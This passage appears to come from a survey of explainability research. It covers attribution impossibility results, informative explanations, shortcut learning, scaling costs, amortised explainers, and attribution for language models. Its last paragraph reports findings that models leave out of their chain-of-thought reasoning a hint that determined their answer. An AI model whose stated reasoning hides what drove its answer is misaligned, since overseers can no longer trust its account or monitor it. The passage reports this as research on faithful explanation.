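Scores can satisfy their definition exactly and still leave the user's question unanswered. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for attribution methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a set of baseline inputs. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's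 score depends only on that feature's function.

Suppose two models with a single feature both output 0 at the baseline $x = 0$ and 3 at the input $x = 2$. The first model's output rises by 1.5 per unit, while the second's rises to 4 at $x = 1$ and then falls by 1 per unit. Completeness requires the feature's score to be 3 for both models. But increasing the feature above 2 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's, so the user can't tell from the score which way to change the feature.

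Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs exist for any two kinds of local behaviour a user may want to tell apart. The theorem requires that the possible models include simple piecewise linear functions and that some baseline inputs lie outside the neighbourhood of interest. Whatever rule the user applies to the scores, its guaranteed success rates for the two behaviours add up to at most 1, which is the total for a coin toss, with a rate of 0.5 for each.

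This is a worst-case result, because the guarantee has to hold for every possible model. Trained networks could be easier to explain, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks per dataset. They used the scores to predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. They checked these predictions by changing the feature by up to 10% of its range.

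SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but all the methods performed close to chance on images. The image results may have little bearing on ordinary uses of heat maps, because each question concerned a single pixel.

Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the gradient shows whether a model is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature. This gives gradient matching some support, since the gradient it tries to match can be used to answer at least that question.

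For other questions, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and running the model directly. If applicant A wants to know whether two more units of income would help, the lender can enter an income of 3 and see the score rise from 2 to 5. Broader questions need more runs. In their example, if there is a known limit on how fast the model's output can change, about 20,000 runs would detect sensitivity to a 10-pixel watermark more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. The user also has to know what to ask, and attributions may still help them choose which features to test first.

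### What an explanation adds to the prediction

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, define how an explanation can add to what a reader already knows. They start with all the models that the reader considers possible. The prediction rules out every model with a different output at the input, and the explanation rules out every model that would have received a different explanation. The explanation is informative if this second step lowers the Rademacher complexity of the remaining set $H$:

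$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\sup_{h \in H}\ \frac{s_1 h(z_1) + \dots + s_m h(z_m)}{m}\,\right].$$

Here $z_1, \dots, z_m$ are random inputs and $s_1, \dots, s_m$ are random labels, each +1 or −1. The complexity is high if, for almost any random labels, the set contains a model that fits them. An informative explanation therefore limits how the model can behave at other inputs.

Faithfulness alone isn't enough, because an explanation that only repeats the model's output is accurate and specific to the input but adds no information beyond the prediction.

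Gradients are also uninformative if the reader knows only that the model is differentiable and has outputs between −1 and 1. The proof takes the model that best fits random labels and changes it only in a tiny region around the explained input, so that it has the required gradient there. Its outputs at the other inputs stay the same, so the models with that gradient can fit random labels as well as the full set of models can. This is still possible if the model's steepness is limited, but not if the rate at which its gradient changes is limited too. SHAP uses a larger part of the input space, but Günther and colleagues prove that it is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. It becomes informative when the depth is limited.

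A developer can make a gradient informative by guaranteeing a limit on how fast the model's gradient changes within a stated radius of the input. The reader then needs to assume only that the model's steepness is limited outside that radius. If applicant A receives the gradient $(0, 1)$ and a guarantee that it stays almost constant within a distance of 0.9, A knows that a raise of less than 0.9 would have almost no effect on its own. POE's stability loss provides no such guarantee about the model.

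The definition classifies explanations as informative or not, without measuring how much they reveal. A gradient counts as informative under any fixed limit on how fast it can change, even a limit so high that the reader learns almost nothing. Someone who wants the reasons for a single decision may also object to a test based on the model's behaviour at other inputs. Günther and colleagues reply that explanation methods depend on how the model behaves around the input or elsewhere, so their output should reveal something about that behaviour.

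### Plausible explanations and better models

People often judge an explanation by its plausibility, meaning how well it matches what they expect the model to use. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested whether training a model for plausible explanations also improves the model. This approach changes the model, unlike POE, but the results are still relevant to the choice of loss because they separate good behaviour, plausibility and fidelity (another word for faithfulness), three goals that people easily confuse.

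They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and trained networks to identify the clothing. They also added shortcuts that often indicated the correct answer: a coloured patch in the corner, a particular type of background, or a tint over the whole image. In the most extreme version, the shortcut matched the correct class in 95% of the training images. In one test set, they assigned the shortcuts at random, so a network that relied on them would do badly.

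Two of the training methods acted on the explanation. One penalised importance scores outside the clothing, and the other matched the scores to its outline. They raised the share of importance on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy with random shortcuts by at most 1.6 points. Methods that changed the training images raised accuracy more, by up to 4.8 points on average. The most effective of these also trained the network on images that showed only the clothing. It worked best when the shortcut was separate from the clothing, as with the patch, and less well with a tint that covered the clothing too.

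Improving a model's behaviour did not reliably raise the fidelity of its explanations. Dembinsky and colleagues measured fidelity by altering parts of the image in order of importance and recording how the output changed. With backgrounds that matched the class 95% of the time, training a convolutional network on images of the clothing alone made it more accurate and more reliant on the clothing, but fidelity fell for all six explanation methods tested.

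In another case, Dembinsky and colleagues combined all the training methods on images with the corner patch. The network became more accurate and its explanations more plausible, but fidelity fell again. They suggest that the explanations shifted towards the clothing more than the network's behaviour did. Before this training, explanations that highlighted the patch could be highly faithful, because the network was using it. Such implausible explanations are the most useful ones for someone checking whether a network relies on shortcuts, but a loss that rewards plausibility would penalise them.

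The apparent ranking of the training methods also depended on how the researchers set the methods' weights. The main results use the weights that gave the highest accuracy with random shortcuts. Choosing the weights for plausibility or fidelity could make a different method look best. The same caution applies if a user sets POE's trade-off weights using only one score.

Dembinsky and colleagues had added the shortcuts themselves, so they could test the networks on the clothing alone and on the shortcut alone. They could then measure how much the networks relied on each without using any explanation. A similar test could show whether the explanation with the lowest loss identifies a shortcut that a network is known to use. The main comparisons by Tadesse and colleagues don't include such a test.

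## Does direct optimisation work for large networks and language models?

Direct optimisation works for image networks, although the tests so far are small. Large language models are harder, because it isn't clear how to define POE's losses for text. No one appears to have applied a multi-property objective such as POE's to a large language model. Recent work on these models focuses on faithfulness, and sometimes also on sparsity.

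### Where the cost comes from

POE scales poorly when it optimises for stability, because each explanation then depends on all the others. For $N$ reference inputs, it has to solve equations with an $N \times N$ matrix for the Gaussian process. The time for exact inference grows with $N^3$, so doubling the number of inputs makes this step take eight times as long. Without stability, POE can explain each input separately, and the total time grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

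The number of features matters less if the smoothness weight is zero, because the same $N \times N$ matrix then applies to every pixel. A nonzero weight links the pixels to each other as well. For 1,000 images of 224 by 224 pixels, there are about 50 million scores, and a matrix linking every pair would fill 20 million gigabytes. A solver can avoid storing it by using one matrix for the links between images and another for the links between pixels. A complexity term rules this out and requires a quadratic program, with about 100 million unknowns in this case.

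On small inputs, POE takes almost no time per setting, LIME takes 0.13 seconds, SmoothGrad takes 0.39 seconds, and AGG and MOFAE take 33 to 41 seconds. Tadesse and colleagues say that POE's advantage grows for larger inputs such as images, but they also name scale as a remaining limitation of POE, AGG and MOFAE. Both can be true because POE slows down when it needs a quadratic program.

Their image tests used at most 1,000 photographs, and only 10 in the comparison with other methods. They explained ResNet-50, which has 25.6 million parameters. A language model with 8 billion parameters is more than 300 times as large.

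Each gradient takes more computation in a larger network, but the network's size doesn't affect the equations that POE solves afterwards. With a shared reference set, POE needs one gradient per reference image. If it uses 1,000 altered copies of each photograph instead, explaining 1,000 photographs takes a million gradients, compared with 50,000 for SmoothGrad with 50 copies of each.

### Training a network to produce explanations

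Amortisation moves most of the computation into a single training run. A second network, the explainer, learns to output the scores for any input, and each explanation then takes one pass through the explainer.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, trained such a network to produce SHAP scores. They didn't need correct scores to train on, because SHAP scores are the solution to a regression. With $v_x(S)$ for the model's output when only the features in $S$ are known, the explainer $\phi$ minimises

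$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_S\Bigl[\Bigl(v_x(S) - v_x(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i(x)\Bigr)^2\Bigr],$$

where the subsets $S$ follow the Shapley weighting. If the scores don't add up to the right total, FastSHAP can divide the difference equally among the features. Suppose the explainer gives applicant B scores of 2.6 for income and 2.0 for savings, which add up to 4.6 instead of 5. Adding 0.2 to each gives 2.8 and 2.2, closer overall to the correct scores of 3 and 2. Jethani and colleagues prove that this correction never makes the scores worse.

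The table shows the times in minutes on two image datasets. KernelSHAP is the standard sampling method for SHAP scores.

| Method | CIFAR-10, training | CIFAR-10, explaining 1,000 images | Imagenette, training | Imagenette, explaining 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 694 | 0.04 | 146 | 0.04 |
| KernelSHAP | none | 454 | none | 1,090 |
| SmoothGrad | none | 1.00 | none | 1.05 |
| Grad-CAM | none | 0.38 | none | 0.30 |

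Training and running FastSHAP takes less time than running KernelSHAP once there are more than about 1,500 CIFAR-10 images or 130 Imagenette images to explain. Compared with SmoothGrad, the thresholds are about 720,000 and 145,000 images. Amortisation therefore helps most when the original method is slow. FastSHAP was the best of eight methods at finding regions whose removal changed the prediction, but not at finding regions that preserved it.

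Situ, Zukerman and colleagues (2021) trained explainers to imitate six existing explanation methods on text classifiers in *Learning to Explain*. Their explainer learns a ranking of the words or a coarse label for each word, such as "high positive", rather than the exact scores, which are noisy. It took 0.15 seconds to explain 100 film reviews, compared with 0.7 seconds for the gradient, 90 for LIME and 649 for KernelSHAP.

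The explainers were usually more stable than the methods they imitated. Situ and colleagues measured stability by comparing the important words in each text with those in its three nearest neighbours, and calculating the overlap as a share of all the important words in the two texts. On news articles, the overlap was 8.2% for LIME and 12.4% for the explainer trained on LIME, compared with 6.2% for random words. Faithfulness was similar. When the news classifier was given only the top words, its prediction matched the one it made from the full text in 100% of cases for LIME and 96% for the explainer.

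This training encourages stability because the explainer fits many texts at once and so tends to learn patterns they share, but the loss never compares two explanations, so stability is not optimised directly. On film reviews, the explainer trained on Deep SHAP, a faster approximation of SHAP for neural networks, was less stable (1.4% overlap) than Deep SHAP itself (2.9%).

Later work on text found that SHAP estimates are unreliable unless they use many samples. In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) ran KernelSHAP on the same restaurant reviews with different random seeds. With 200 samples per review, two runs agreed on only 1.1 of their top five words on average. With 8,000 samples, they agreed on 3.7, but each explanation took about two minutes.

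Yang and colleagues trained an explainer on scores from a slower, more stable estimator. The explainer cut the time needed to explain a review from 3.47 seconds to under 0.05, and 5,000 training texts were enough for high accuracy. However, the stable estimator took about three minutes per review, so scoring 5,000 reviews would take roughly 255 hours on one graphics processor. The explainer always gives the same text the same scores, but it can give similar texts different scores.

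*Stochastic Amortization* (2024) reduces the computation needed to prepare training scores by using quick, noisy estimates from KernelSHAP and other methods. A network trained with squared error learns the average of its training scores, so random errors tend to cancel, though consistent errors don't. Training without prepared scores can also be difficult. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that FastSHAP was unstable when adapted to the language model BERT and took three days to converge on one graphics processor. The explainer and the model it explained both had to fit in memory, which left room for only one text at a time. This problem would be worse for a much larger model.

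Tadesse and colleagues suggest amortisation as a way to scale up POE. An explainer $E_\theta$ could learn to balance gradient matching and stability by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{x, x'}\Bigl[\lambda_F \bigl\|E_\theta(x) - \nabla f(x)\bigr\|^2 + \lambda_R\, s(x, x')\,\bigl\|E_\theta(x) - E_\theta(x')\bigr\|^2\Bigr]$$

over random pairs of inputs. Each training step would need only a few inputs, not the full matrix. Function matching, infidelity, smoothness and the total size of the scores would be easy to add, because each concerns one input at a time. Maximum difference would be harder, since a small random batch is unlikely to contain the worst pair. The explainer could also take the trade-off weights as an input, so that users could change the balance without retraining it.

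The explainer would approximate POE's optimum, and could be far from it on unusual inputs. A user could check the explainer's gradient-matching loss on any one input by calculating the gradient there, but they would need many explanations to check its stability.

### What POE's losses would mean for text

POE needs a single output to explain, a gradient with one entry per feature, and a measure of how similar inputs and features are. None of these is straightforward for a language model.

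A language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The French words before "noir" help predict it, but "black" accounts for its meaning. An explanation that scores all the earlier tokens measures something different from one that scores only the English sentence.

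Nguyen used Integrated Gradients to explain each token of a model's answers to 120 factual questions. Tokens the model had already generated received 29% of the total attribution, and the question received 25%. Someone who wanted to know how the question affected the answer could wrongly conclude that the question mattered little. Before optimising an explanation, a user has to choose which output to explain, which features can receive scores, and what stays fixed.

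Sarpong and Commey add that a feature could be anything from part of a word to a whole retrieved document. If the prompt contains worked examples, the user may want a score for each example. Methods that evaluate the model many times also need a great deal of compute for the largest models.

Researchers can't increase a word slightly, so they take the gradient with respect to the word's embedding, a list of often thousands of numbers that represents it inside the model. Each word then has a slope for every number in its embedding, and researchers have to reduce these slopes to one score. A small change to an embedding usually doesn't produce another word, so the gradient describes inputs that no user could type. Function matching has a similar problem, because $w \cdot x$ has no meaning until someone turns the words into numbers, for example 1 for present and 0 for absent.

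A stability loss that measures similarity by shared words would make the explanations for "The film is good" and "The film is not good" more alike, even though the sentences have opposite meanings. Situ and colleagues tried two other measures, one based on shared phrases and one on BERT's representations of the texts. Few texts in ordinary collections are close variants of each other, so *Explaining text classifiers through progressive neighborhood approximation with realistic samples* (2023) tested stability on sentences built from templates.

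Subtracting scores position by position may compare different words even when two texts are clearly similar, because adding one word at the start moves every other word along by one place. Smoothness is also a doubtful goal for text. Neighbouring pixels often belong to the same object, but in "not a good film", "not" should probably have a very different score from "a".

Long answers are harder to explain because a prompt can also influence the final answer through the model's intermediate reasoning. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) adds up the influence along every path from the prompt to the answer. Suppose a prompt word directly accounts for 20% of the final token, and a token in the reasoning accounts for the other 80%. If the prompt word accounts for half of that reasoning token, its total share is $0.2 + 0.8 \times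 0.5 = 0.6$. This method improved faithfulness by up to 40% on average.

### Optimising scores for parts of a language model

The closest method to POE for language models mostly scores the model's internal parts, such as neurons and attention heads, rather than its input. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, look for a ranking $S$ whose top $k$ parts are enough to preserve the model's behaviour, for every $k$:

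$$\min_S\ \mathbb{E}_k\bigl[L(\text{model with only the top } k \text{ parts intact})\bigr].$$

Each training step picks a random $k$ and replaces the activity of the lower-ranked parts with their activity on a contrasting input. It then adjusts the scores to reduce the loss. The cut-off is gradual during training so the loss has a useful gradient.

One run produces a single ranking that covers the whole range from sparse to complete explanations, without a trade-off weight. Training separate masks for different levels of sparsity took about 50 times as much compute. However, if the best single part isn't in the best pair, no ranking can be optimal for both sizes.

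Arora and colleagues tested models of up to 8 billion parameters. Their method came first on a public benchmark for finding the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour, with an average score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. The score can exceed 1 because removing some parts can strengthen the behaviour beyond its original level, so a higher score doesn't always mean a closer match to the full model. They therefore also measured how often the retained parts gave the original answer, with more emphasis on small sets, and again report strong results. Their objective has terms for faithfulness and sparsity but not for stability.

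### Building faithfulness into the model

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, change the model so that its explanations can be faithful. They define faithfulness by two conditions, agreement and validity. Agreement, which is similar to low infidelity, requires the scores to predict the effect of a change to the model or its input within a set tolerance. Validity requires the model's training to have covered changes of that kind, so that the model is not judged by its response to inputs unlike its training data.

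Steerling-8B learns to fill in masked words, so masking a word to measure its effect gives the model a kind of input it saw in training. It also passes its predictions through a layer of concepts that people can understand, such as "sports" or "formal tone". Each prediction is the exact sum of the concepts' contributions and a remainder. The training data is labelled with concepts from a library of more than 33,000.

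Madsen and colleagues trained models of different sizes, with and without the concept layer, across a thousandfold range of computing power. The layer reduced performance slightly, and this loss didn't grow with scale. Larger models predicted concepts more accurately. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

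The conditions don't require explanations to be short, nor do they require similar texts to have similar explanations. Agreement, like infidelity, depends on which changes the user tests, so scores that correctly predict the effect of masking one sentence may be wrong about masking two. Like ExpO and R2ET, the approach can't explain a model that is already in use.

### Training models to explain themselves in words

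In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained language models to describe the results of experiments on a model. A copy of the model learns to answer questions about the original, which stays fixed. The correct answers come from running the experiments, so the training rewards descriptions for being accurate rather than plausible.

In one task, Li and colleagues added a hint such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions. The explainer had to predict whether removing the hint would change the model's answer and, if so, to what. In another task, it had to predict the effect of replacing some of the model's internal activity with activity from a different input. The table shows how often the explainer's full answer was correct when the model under study was Qwen3-8B.

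| Explainer | Removing a hint | Replacing internal activity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

Most of the improvement came from training, but Qwen also explained itself better than Llama explained it. Li and colleagues attribute this to the explainer's access to its own internal workings. In a third task, describing what activates a feature inside Llama-3.1-8B, the slightly older Llama-3-8B scored 77.0 out of 100, about the same as the 76.2 scored by Llama-3.1-8B itself. The advantage may therefore come from similar internal representations, which closely related models share.

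The hints all had the same form, so the results don't show that the explainer could report an unfamiliar kind of influence. Li and colleagues recommend checking such explanations against direct experiments when the stakes are high.

Unlike these explanations, chain-of-thought reasoning can change a model's answer, because the model writes it first and then uses it as input. This reasoning can also be unfaithful. Li and colleagues cite earlier findings that models fail to mention a hint in their reasoning even when the hint determined the answer. The training Li and colleagues use doesn't correct this, because it changes only the copy. The original model can go on using hints without mentioning them, even if the copy predicts their effect correctly.
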